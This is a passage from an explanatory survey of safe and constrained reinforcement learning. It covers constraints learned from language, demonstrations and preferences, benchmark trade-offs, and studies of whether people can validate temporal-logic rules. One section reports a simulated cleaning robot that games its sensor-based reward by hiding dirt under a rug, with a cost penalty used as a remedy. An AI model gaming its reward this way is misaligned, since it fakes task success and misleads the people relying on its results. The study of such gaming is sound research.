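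In another test, the instruction specified a cube of a certain colour when the only object of that colour was a cylinder. The arm still followed the order of colours in 64% of trials. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the user's intent determines whether the arm should accept the substitute or refuse. With Feng and colleagues' form, a user could at least see which object the system was looking for. Here the interpretation exists only inside a network, and the user is not told that a cylinder has replaced the cube.

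The sentences in these tests followed fixed patterns, such as "avoid the" followed by an object's name, and the training signal came from distances measured in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues had considered using vision-language models to judge violations instead, and tested eleven of them on 500 images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the failures, and four models missed at least 98% of them. For now, training an agent to follow such sentences still relies on a handwritten cost function.

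### DialogueSTL

Instead of guessing what an ambiguous sentence means, a program can ask. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, present DialogueSTL, which translates a sentence into temporal logic with time limits. The user also supplies one or two demonstrations. For the instruction "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", the program works as follows:

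1. It matches each phrase with a proposition it knows, here "lamp on" and "item on robot", and lists nine formulas that could connect them.
2. It asks whether the lamp has to come first. If the user says yes, six formulas drop out.
3. It asks for missing details, such as which cube the user means and how many seconds each part may take.
4. It tests the remaining three formulas on the demonstration. The full demonstration must satisfy the formula, and an unfinished part of it must not, since the user would have stopped earlier if that had been enough.

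The result is

$$F_{[0,15]}\big(\text{lamp on} \wedge F_{[0,10]}\,\text{purple cube on robot}\big),$$

which requires the lamp to be on at some moment within 15 seconds and the robot to have the cube within 10 seconds of that moment. If the program can't match a phrase, it asks the user to reword it. Mohammadinejad and colleagues then trained a deep reinforcement learning agent with the formula's robustness as the reward.

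In tests on paraphrases of ten sentences, DialogueSTL found the intended formula in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the sentence, and needed between one and three answers from the user on average. But the "user" was a program that knew the correct formula. A person might misunderstand a question or not know how many seconds to allow. For the rule "always don't hit into walls", DialogueSTL asks how long the rule should apply, and the simulated user answers 1,000 seconds, so the rule expires after about 17 minutes even though the sentence said "always".

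Questions also can't correct a formula that is wrong from the start. For "turn on the lamp before picking up the purple cube", the intended formula is

$$F_{[0,10]}\big(\text{lamp on}\ U_{[0,8]}\ \text{purple cube on robot}\big).$$

By the usual definition, "until" is satisfied as soon as its second part is true, even if the first part never was. So a robot that picks up the cube in the dark within ten seconds satisfies the formula. DialogueSTL produced the intended formula for 77% of the paraphrases, and each counted as a success. Asking the user about behaviour, for example "May the robot pick up the cube while the lamp is off?", would have exposed the mistake, because the answer would contradict the formula.

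### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Some rules are easier to show than to state. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers a constraint from demonstrations by people who obey it. The program is given the reward and identifies behaviour that the reward doesn't explain. In the delivery example, a short trip earns a reward of 10 and a long one earns 6. If the manager steers the robot and takes the long route every time, something on the short route is probably forbidden. The program repeatedly trains an agent under the constraints found so far, then adds a constraint against things the agent does that the demonstrators don't. It stops when the agent behaves like the demonstrators.

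Several constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The manager may be avoiding the staff area, a carpet in it, or any room with people. These rules lead to different behaviour in another building. If the program stores the constraint as a neural network or a long list of states and actions, the manager can't tell which rule it has learned.

In *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025), the program writes its constraints as logical rules. A deep reinforcement learning agent proposes an action that it rates highest but the experts never take. A second program, which infers general rules from examples, turns this case into a rule. The agent then receives a penalty for breaking the rule, and the process repeats. In a traffic simulation, the program learned two rules that amount to "do not leave the road" and "do not enter a junction on red".

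A person can correct a rule while the program is forming it. Deane and Ray describe a user who sees "do not leave the road", knows that drivers sometimes have to go round a pothole, and rejects the rule or supplies an example of the exception. The program then searches for a better rule. Without such help, the agent can still learn the exception from new demonstrations. Each rule is only a penalty, and newer rules carry larger penalties, so avoiding the pothole outweighs staying on the road. However, the newest rule is not always the most important.

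The learned rules are short, but their meaning depends on the terms in them. Under the pothole rule, roughly, a move is invalid if the car is "before a pothole" in some direction and does not go in that direction. Deane and Ray do not define "before a pothole". The rule makes sense if the direction is the way around the pothole. But if the term works like the similar one for junctions, the direction is towards the pothole, and the rule forbids every move except driving into it. Users would need to know which direction is meant before they could approve the rule. The paper is a three-page abstract that shows how revision could work, but it reports no performance figures and no test of whether people can do it.

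In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed *policy orchestration*, which trains one policy to maximise the reward and a separate one to follow constraints learned from demonstrations. An orchestrator chooses which of the two acts at each step. They tested it on Pac-Man, using demonstrations in which the player did not eat ghosts, although the game gives points for doing so. An observer can see which policy is in control at every step, and so can tell whether the constrained policy made Pac-Man turn away from a ghost it could eat. This is more information about a single action than is available for most agents, but it does not include the constraint itself, so the observer still has to guess that ghosts are the reason.

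### Constraints inferred from preferences

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. Comparing two recordings is easier, and Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from such comparisons. For each pair of runs, the person says which is safer and whether each run is acceptable. A neural network estimates a total cost $\hat{C}$ for each run, and training adjusts it so that

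$$P(\text{run 1 is safer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{C}_2 - \hat{C}_1)}}$$

matches the answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Training also pushes the estimated cost below zero for acceptable runs and above zero for unacceptable ones. The user never has to name a budget.

Comparisons rank the runs but do not show how far apart their costs are, which is a problem because a budget limits the average cost. Suppose the true budget is 20, nine runs cost 10 each, and in the tenth a collision leads to further collisions and a cost of 200. The average is 29, which is over budget. An estimate of 30 for the tenth run would fit the same answers, since that run would still be the worst and still unacceptable, but the average would be only 12. The agent would then train as if it were well within budget.

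Li and colleagues counter this with a "dead zone". Training pushes the estimates for unacceptable runs above a positive number δ instead of above zero, which raises the estimated average. The table lists return first and true cost second for three simulated navigation tasks.

| Task and budget | Trained on true costs | With dead zone | Standard comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 24.3, 27.0 |
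| Push a box, 35 | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 4.1, 41.9 |
| Press a button, 40 | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | 9.0, 50.8 |

The standard model exceeded the budget in all three tasks, as expected, and the dead zone corrected this. However, the 20,000 answers per task came from a program that knew the true costs and the budget, not from a person, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes consistent answers without mistakes. The result is also harder to read than a budget. Instead of a limit such as "at most 0.2 crossings per trip", a manager has a network whose scores have no unit, and the limit is only implicit in thousands of answers.

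### Preferences with reasons

A comparison does not show why the person preferred one run. If the manager prefers a slow trip round the staff area to a fast trip through it, the program can't determine whether the manager chose it for the route or the speed. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) therefore also ask the person for a reason, which they call a justification.

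The study used a car-racing game and real users. A neural network first learns to imitate the game from recordings, so nobody has to cause real accidents to produce examples. The user then drives in this imitation for about five minutes, sometimes driving unsafely on purpose. In an earlier method, a computer constructed informative clips, which took more than three minutes per clip and about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best result.

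The user then watches pairs of clips and says whether the car stays off the grass in each. Only if both clips are safe does the program ask which one the user prefers. The answers become training targets for the probability that the first clip is better:

| First clip | Second clip | User's preference | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | not asked | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | first | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | neither | 0.5 |
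| Safe | Safe | second | 0.25 |
| Unsafe | Safe | not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | not asked | 0.5 |

A safety reason therefore outweighs a preference for speed. The last row shows one weakness. A clip in which the car briefly touches the grass and one in which it drives across a field count as equally good.

With 500 answers, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the two versions trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends that the others took too fast. Its return was lower, but the difference was statistically significant against only one of them. Giving reasons added little time, with each answer taking 7.9 seconds compared with 7.1 and 7.4 seconds for the other versions. When Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips with random ones, the car trained with reasons lost less performance than the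 others and still mostly stayed off the grass.

At eight seconds each, the previous method's 20,000 answers would take a person about 44 hours, while the 500 answers here took just over an hour.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritize safety. The proof shows that answers with a safety reason tend to influence the model more during training, which makes the effect plausible but does not limit how often the car leaves the road. The method merges speed and safety into one learned reward instead of producing a separate constraint, so an observer again can't tell from the reward alone why the car slowed down. The stored answers are easier to interpret because they record which clips the user considered unsafe.

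### Written principles for language models

Companies that train large language models use similar methods. In Safe RLHF, introduced by Josef Dai and colleagues in 2023, people compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model and the others train a cost model, much like the separate costs of a constrained Markov decision process. Li and colleagues also tried their dead zone on this data, with a small language model. Other developers write the rules down. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model also compares answers using those principles, which replaces people's judgements of harmlessness. Anthropic has since published the principles for its Claude models,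 so anyone can read and object to them, but the developers choose them and users can't amend them. A reader of the principles, like the owner of a robot that takes instructions in English, also can't see what the network has learned from the sentences.

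## What constraints cost in task performance

A constraint can only remove policies from the agent's options. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, write the set of policies that respect every budget as

$$\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \{\pi \in \Pi : J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k\},$$

where Π contains all the policies the agent could learn. Every policy in $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is also in Π, so

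$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J_R(\pi) \ \le\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_R(\pi).$$

The best return under a constraint therefore cannot exceed the best return without it. The difference is the loss due to the constraint, such as the delivery robot's drop from 10 to 6.8. The loss is zero if the best unconstrained policy already stays within the budget, and it can only stay the same or grow as the budget tightens. The same argument applies to limits on a policy's form, such as the limit on the length of racing programs, which led to slower laps.

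However, the argument concerns the best possible policy, which training often fails to find. It also equates performance with the written reward, which may not capture what the user wants.

### Prices on standard benchmarks

To estimate how much a constraint reduces task performance, researchers train agents with and without it on shared test tasks. OpenAI's Safety Gym helped establish these tasks in 2019, with simulated robots that had to reach goals and avoid hazards. Safety-Gymnasium replaced it in 2023 and is now the most widely used benchmark of this kind. *CRAX* adapts some of its tasks and adds new ones, all running on graphics processors. Its full set of experiments took two weeks instead of nearly a year, which made it practical to train ten agents for each result.

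The table gives the average return first and the average cost second, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In Point Goal, a simple robot drives from goal to goal among hazards. It can drive through all the hazards on level 1, and level 2 adds solid ones. In Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

| Training method | Point Goal, level 1 | Point Goal, level 2 | Humanoid Velocity, level 1 |
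|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 36.6, 100.4 | 30.0, 97.3 | 5,376, 1,153 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 27.1, 10.2 | 23.5, 50.2 | 2,221, 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3, 24.9 | 16.7, 7.3 | 2,443, 12.0 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 34.0, 24.9 | 25.6, 25.3 | 2,416, 14.3 |
| P3O (penalty rises after violations) | 33.6, 25.2 | 64.1, 23.4 | 1,626, 19.3 |
| FOCOPS (limits each policy change) | 37.2, 25.1 | 73.3, 24.6 | 228, 3.1 |

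On the first level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian lost about 6% of the return and reduced the cost by three quarters. The robot can usually drive around a hazard without losing much time. In one recorded episode, an unconstrained agent drove through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent avoided most hazards and reached 31. With the speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian lost more than half the return, because the robot earns reward by moving forward and the rule limits how fast it may do so.

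Some of the apparent loss in return comes from the training method rather than the rule. On the second level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian used less than a third of its budget and earned a return of 16.7, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the same budget. Someone who had tried only PPO-Lagrangian would have concluded that the rule cuts the return by almost half. But FOCOPS barely learned to walk in Humanoid Velocity, so it doesn't suit every task. Across all 24 combinations of task and level, PPO-Lagrangian met the budget most often (96%) but had the best return among the safe agents in only two. P3O had the best return in eight and met the budget in 71%.

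Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium itself, again with a budget of 25. The next table lists four of them, with return first and cost second. CPO stands for constrained policy optimisation, and CSPO is their own method.

| Training method | Point robot, goals | Car robot, goals | Hopping robot, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8, 23.7 | 27.1, 24.0 | 1,692, 7.1 |
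| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8, 22.0 | 27.7, 26.8 | 607, 22.6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 6.4, 25.1 | 6.2, 24.6 | 1,579, 21.4 |
| CPO | 22.6, 26.9 | 26.7, 27.4 | 1,639, 28.1 |

PPO-Lagrangian got a higher return than CSPO with the car, but it exceeded the constraint budget, so comparing returns alone would be misleading. The table can rank the algorithms, but without an unconstrained agent it doesn't show how much the constraint reduced return.

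The rankings also differ between the two benchmarks. PID control did about as well as the plain multiplier on the first level of Point Goal in *CRAX*, but far worse on the Safety-Gymnasium version. FOCOPS had the highest return on the *CRAX* level, but on Safety-Gymnasium it earned only 15.6 and exceeded the budget with a cost of 30.8. The tasks and settings are not identical, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer cannot assume that the best method on one benchmark will also be the best on a similar task.

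Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. *CRAX* found that with three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average score extended about 40% of the average to either side, and with five runs about 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to score similarly, so the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20. Many of the experiments described in earlier sections used only three to five runs.

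### Why a constrained agent can score higher

On the second level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as the unconstrained PPO agent. This is consistent with the argument about shrinking sets, because the policy FOCOPS found was also available to PPO, which failed to find it.

In another *CRAX* task, where the robot pushes a block to a goal, the results depended heavily on the training settings. PPO-Lagrangian earned 25.3 with the standard settings and 81.2 with a lower limit on how far each update can change the policy, at almost the same constraint cost. The unconstrained agent earned 64.5 with the standard limit. It could presumably have matched 81.2 with better settings, since it is also allowed to use any policy that stays within the budget.

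The time saved by avoiding obstacles cannot fully explain the Point Goal result. An agent trained with another method, PPOSauté, earned a return of 61.3 on the same level, twice PPO's, even though it broke the rule more than PPO did, with a cost of 126.9.

In other studies, the rule itself probably helped the agent explore. Rules against pointless turning may have steered the Turtlebot away from useless behaviour. A rule can also lengthen exploration by preventing violations that would end an episode early, which is the hot dog study's explanation for the success of its barrier functions. In both cases, the person who wrote the rule knew something about the task that the agent would otherwise have had to discover.

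A constraint can also hinder exploration. *CRAX* reports that agents trained directly on its hardest levels often struggle to find a good policy. One remedy is to add the constraint only halfway through training. This helped a two-legged robot that had to place its feet between hazards, because agents constrained from the start had become too cautious and left much of their budget unused. With a robot arm, however, most of the methods were still over budget at the end of training, apparently because behavior learned without the constraint was hard to undo.

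### Return against budget

A single pair of return and cost values describes the trade-off at only one budget. *CRAX* also gives results for PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, a rough version of the curves that Spoor and colleagues plotted. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return considerably more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

Theory predicts this shape for the best policies. Suppose the best return is 20 with a budget of 15 and 30 with a budget of 35. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the policies that achieve these returns has an average return of 25 and an average cost of at most 25. The best return with a budget of 25 is therefore at least 25. Tightening that budget to 15 lowers the best return by at least 5, while loosening it to 35 raises the best return by at most 5.

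The curve for the best policies can therefore flatten as the budget grows but never steepen. If a measured curve steepens, as it did for the hopping robot that Spoor and colleagues studied, the agents in the flat part could have done better.

A curve also allows a fairer comparison of algorithms. If one agent has both a higher return and a higher cost than another, neither is clearly better, and a different starting value for the multiplier might have given the other agent the higher return and cost. *SHAPO* (2026) therefore plots return against cost rate for several starting values. It reports that its method improves the trade-off across the whole range, which is stronger evidence than a higher return at one point.

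### Violations during training

The final cost also omits violations during training. *CRAX* measures how far the cost exceeds the budget, averages this excess over training and divides it by the budget. For example, if an agent with a budget of 25 has a cost of 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second, the average excess is 12.5 and the score is 0.5.

In Humanoid Velocity, P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, well within the budget, but its score was above 1, which means that its cost during training exceeded the budget by an average of more than 100%. PID control produced smaller violations than the plain multiplier on every task where either exceeded the budget, as its designers intended.

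Belouadah and colleagues count how often an agent goes over budget after the first 30% of training and how long it takes to recover. CSPO speeds up recovery by adding a temporary amount to the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ J_C - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla J_C$ measures how strongly a small change to the network changes the cost, and α sets how strong the correction is. The correction disappears once the agent is within budget. It is weaker where small changes to the network have large effects on the cost, so that the agent does not overshoot. A simulated four-legged robot took an average of 5.3 rounds of training to recover where the cost was most sensitive and 3.6 where it was least sensitive.

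### What an average hides

Suppose an agent has a budget of 25 and its costs over 100 episodes are as follows:

| Episodes | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | 1,425 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All 100 | average 24.25 | 2,425 |

The agent's average cost is within budget, although one episode in 20 has a cost eight times the limit. Another agent might have almost the same average with a cost of 24 or 25 in every episode. A building manager would hardly consider the two equally safe, but the usual constraint does not distinguish between them.

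Li and colleagues added a dead zone to their cost estimates because of such uneven costs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports the average cost and two rates: the share of episodes over budget and the share that cost more than four times the budget, which it calls catastrophes. In its hardest driving test, a PPO-Lagrangian agent went over budget in 39.2% of episodes, and 31.6% were catastrophes, so most of its violations were large. The average cost was also over budget in this test, since the catastrophes alone push it above 31.

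Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limits on average cost overlook rare but severe events, and design their training method around them. *SHAPO* examines the spread of costs across episodes and finds that its method and the standard ones all lower the average, but only its own consistently reduces the highest-cost episodes. A user who cares about the worst episodes should therefore ask for the rate of severe violations, or state the constraint as a limit on that rate.

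### Conflicting and unattainable rules

Sometimes no policy can both obey the rules and do the task. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) mentions the extreme case in which forbidden areas completely block the path to the goal. Even the best possible agent would then reach the goal safely in none of its episodes. Scores under different sets of rules are therefore hard to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the rules allowed fewer safe successes.

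It can be hard to tell such a conflict from a failure of training. In a *CRAX* task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. With two restricted feet, PPO-Lagrangian earned 15.5, nearly as much as the unconstrained agent's 16.8. With four restricted feet, every agent that stayed within the budget earned 0.1 or less. Perhaps the robot cannot walk on its two middle legs, or perhaps no algorithm learned how. A steadily growing multiplier can reveal an impossible budget, but it would not help here, because an agent that makes no progress meets the budget easily.

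A rule may also be attainable from some states and not from others. Shields steer an agent away from states that obey the rule now but make a later violation unavoidable, and Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, look for the same kind of state. If h(s) is above zero in every forbidden state and at or below zero elsewhere, they test a state by calculating

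$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t),$$

the worst value of h on the way under the policy that keeps this value lowest. The agent can still obey the rule only if the result is zero or less.

These states are a particular problem in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. If an operator stopped every recorded run just before a collision, the data contain no violations, and the last states look safe. To address this, Xue and colleagues have a language model write a deliberately cautious cost function from a description of the rule, then use a learned model of the robot to simulate what would have happened next.

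The Lagrangian method is also less stable offline. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it may oscillate or produce agents so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Zhu, Ying and Wei, in *Divide and Conquer*, attribute part of the problem to training that treats safe and unsafe states alike, which can leave the agent without a feasible solution when constraints conflict. Their method, SEVPO, separates the two:

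1. It learns a deliberately pessimistic estimate of future cost in each state, and uses it to decide which states are safe.
2. In safe states, it seeks reward within the constraints.
3. In unsafe states, it ignores the reward and looks for the way out with the lowest cost.

Zhu and colleagues report high reward and strict safety on recordings of varying quality. They also trained a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, from recorded data alone.

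Penalizing violations lets the agent act sensibly when it can no longer satisfy every rule, but someone still has to weight the violations against each other, as they would otherwise have to weight goals. Suppose the delivery robot's battery is nearly empty and the only charger within reach is across the staff area. If each of the five steps through the area carries a penalty of 1 and getting stranded carries a penalty of 50, the robot should cross. If the penalty for getting stranded is only 3, it should stop where it is.

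In *LexiSafe* (2026), the agent first learns to avoid unsafe behavior and then learns to earn reward within the safe region. The second phase still needs a penalty for unsafe behavior so that the agent does not forget what it learned in the first. An engineer can set the size of this penalty by hand, but according to the paper, this can be slow and the best value can vary from case to case.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

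So far, performance has meant the written reward. If that reward measures the wrong thing, a constraint may improve what the user cares about. Osei (2026) built a small test of this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. Specification gaming means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the robot's reward comes from this count. The true aim is to get dirt into the bin, but the robot never receives a reward for that. It gets small hints for approaching dirt or the bin, but these do not change which policy is best.

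After 500 episodes of training, a deep Q-network brought the sensor's count to 23 out of a possible 24 without delivering any dirt. It had covered two of the dirty cells. Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and another for still carrying dirt at the end of an episode. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view falls into one of these rows:

| What happens to the dirt | Gain in the sensor's count | Delivered | Cost |
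|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Taken to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row, the gain equals the delivery plus the cost, so the same holds for the whole episode. The cost is therefore exactly how much the sensor's count overstates the work done. If a hard constraint capped the cost at K, the robot would deliver at least the sensor's gain minus K. This doesn't guarantee clean floors, since a robot that does nothing has no gain and no cost. Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost and did not train an agent with such a cap.

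The constrained agent also reached a count of 23, but it delivered two pieces of dirt and covered none. The written reward was unchanged, while the true result improved from zero to two out of four. Osei writes that the final policy did not abandon dirt, but the reported cost of 1 means the robot ended the episode with a piece still on board. Osei also lists the baseline's gain as 2, but the count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 is a gain of 3.

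The improvement cannot be credited to the penalty alone, because the constrained agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of cleaning without covering dirt. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the baseline. The penalty presumably made covering dirt unattractive, while the demonstrations showed the robot what to do instead. Training one agent with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations would test this. The results also come from one layout and one final test of each agent.

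The remedy worked because the designer knew both tricks and could write a cost function for each. In a real building, a robot might find a trick that nobody has listed.

### Safety gains without anticipation

In driving simulators, the cost usually appears only when a collision happens. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tests whether CLIP, a model that compares images with text, can provide an earlier warning. CLIP scores each image of the scene against descriptions such as a car about to hit a barrier. Images that resemble descriptions of good driving earn the agent a small bonus. The scores for bad driving are used to update the Lagrange multiplier, as described earlier.

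The table compares this method with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian by the share of catastrophic episodes. The driving settings, from easy to hard, used 3, 5 and 10 training runs per method, with 50 test episodes for each. The last column gives the 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
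| Driving, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Driving, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Car among puddles | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The method helped in the hardest setting, hurt in the easiest and had no clear effect elsewhere. The size of the gain is uncertain, because two sets of runs with the same configuration differed by 8.2 points in the hard setting. Some of the gain may also come from inactivity. With CLIP, 28.6% of the hard episodes had no cost and hardly any return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian.

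The gain did not come from the multiplier. Recalculating the recorded updates without the CLIP term changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004 in every run. The update also averages over many episodes, so it would lose information about when a warning occurred even if CLIP were perfectly accurate.

On a simulated racetrack, the study tested whether CLIP's danger scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. It calculated the probability that a moment shortly before contact scored higher than a moment without contact. A useless signal gives 0.5, and all 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower just before a collision. The number of steps since the start of the episode was a slightly better warning, at 0.512 to 0.614. The study did not repeat this check in the driving settings, so the cause of the gain there remains unknown.

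The racetrack also shows how a cost can measure the wrong thing. No agent completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across the groups of agents, average cost rose with distance driven (correlation 0.978). A low cost therefore mostly meant that the car had barely moved, and ranking the agents by cost alone would have made the least active ones look safest.

The choice of comparison could even change which agents looked safer. On the racetrack, agents with CLIP had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes. The rate was 2.5% for PPO-Lagrangian agents with closely matched settings and 18.3% for others with different settings and random seeds.

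## Whether people can check a written constraint

Software can verify that an agent obeys a rule, but a person has to validate the rule itself by reading it and looking for unwanted behaviour that it permits. For example, the delivery robot's temporal logic rule covers the staff area, the scan and the arrival at the desk, but not where the parcel ends up. A robot that scans the parcel, leaves it beside the scanner and drives to the desk without it still obeys the rule.

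### How often researchers test their claims

None of the 25 papers in the literature search by Siu and colleagues had tested whether outsiders can check a constraint written in temporal logic. Three cited social science research to support their approach, but none built it into their method.

A search of one database can miss papers, but the pattern suggests that researchers took the point for granted. Siu and colleagues cite the hot dog study as one example of this assumption. They then ran their own test.

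### The capture-the-flag experiment

The study by Siu and colleagues had 62 adult participants, recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods.

Each question showed a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag, together with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

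- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They received a small payment for every correct answer. They averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30 (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

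Picking answers at random would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, which is higher than the average participant's score.

The specifications appeared in three formats: a formula, English text with one condition per line, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot have been the only obstacle, since people who read a rule in English still had to work out which plans it allowed. Longer and more deeply nested specifications did not lead to significantly more mistakes. However, even the longest had only 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues point out that most real robots would need more complicated rules.

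### Approving bad rules

Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. They were usually right when a specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Approving a bad rule is the more dangerous error in a safety check because it passes the rule on to the robot, while rejecting a good one wastes some time.

Siu and colleagues offer two explanations. Psychologists have found that people take longer to process negative cases and tend to avoid the effort. Participants may also have stopped as soon as they found one winning plan, without checking whether the rule allowed losing plans as well.

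On average, participants were more confident when they answered correctly, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and individual scores varied widely. The 13 people who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest link between experts' confidence and their accuracy, but the result gives a manager no reason to accept a rule just because an expert feels sure about it.

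Siu told MIT News that claims of interpretability might hold "in some restricted and abstract sense", but not for anything close to practical validation. The paper is more careful and does not predict how well people would check real robots, because real users would know their system better and face different consequences for mistakes.

### Drawing example paths

Participants may have done badly because they answered too quickly. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Siu co-wrote, tested whether people judge a rule better if they first have to work through examples of it, an approach known in education research as active learning.

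The 55 participants again came mostly from the general public. In a simpler game, a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications and now had only two answers to choose from: blue always wins, or blue can lose.

One group answered without drawing paths. The other two had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. One such losing path is enough to prove a specification invalid. In one of these two groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

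| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

Four more people thought aloud while they worked, and Hurley and colleagues analysed them separately. The accuracy and time figures leave out the eight people who gave up.

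Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time and may not have improved accuracy, but with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. It also lasted only one session, while much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses of a semester or more.

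Without feedback, 34% of participants' paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%. Some mistakes were small, such as missing a time limit by one step, but some participants ignored whole parts of a specification.

Understanding a rule was also not enough to judge it. When a specification was valid, correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with paths that satisfied it, but when it was invalid, the wrong answers were more likely to. A person who draws three winning paths that obey a bad rule has understood the rule but has not found the losing path that it also allows. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing paths may focus people's attention too narrowly on the few they have in mind.

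Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve bad rules did not clearly reappear and is less certain than the low accuracy. The finding about confidence held up better. No group was significantly more confident when right, and people with more experience in science and engineering were more confident even about their wrong answers.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

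It would be a mistake to conclude that people did 20 points better in the second experiment, because guessing earns more when there are fewer answers. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n answers on the rest. The expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}.$$

An accuracy of 45% corresponds to k = 17.5% with three possible answers, and 65% corresponds to k = 30% with two. The gap therefore shrinks from 20 points to about 12, though this estimate is rough because people who lean towards "valid" are not guessing evenly.

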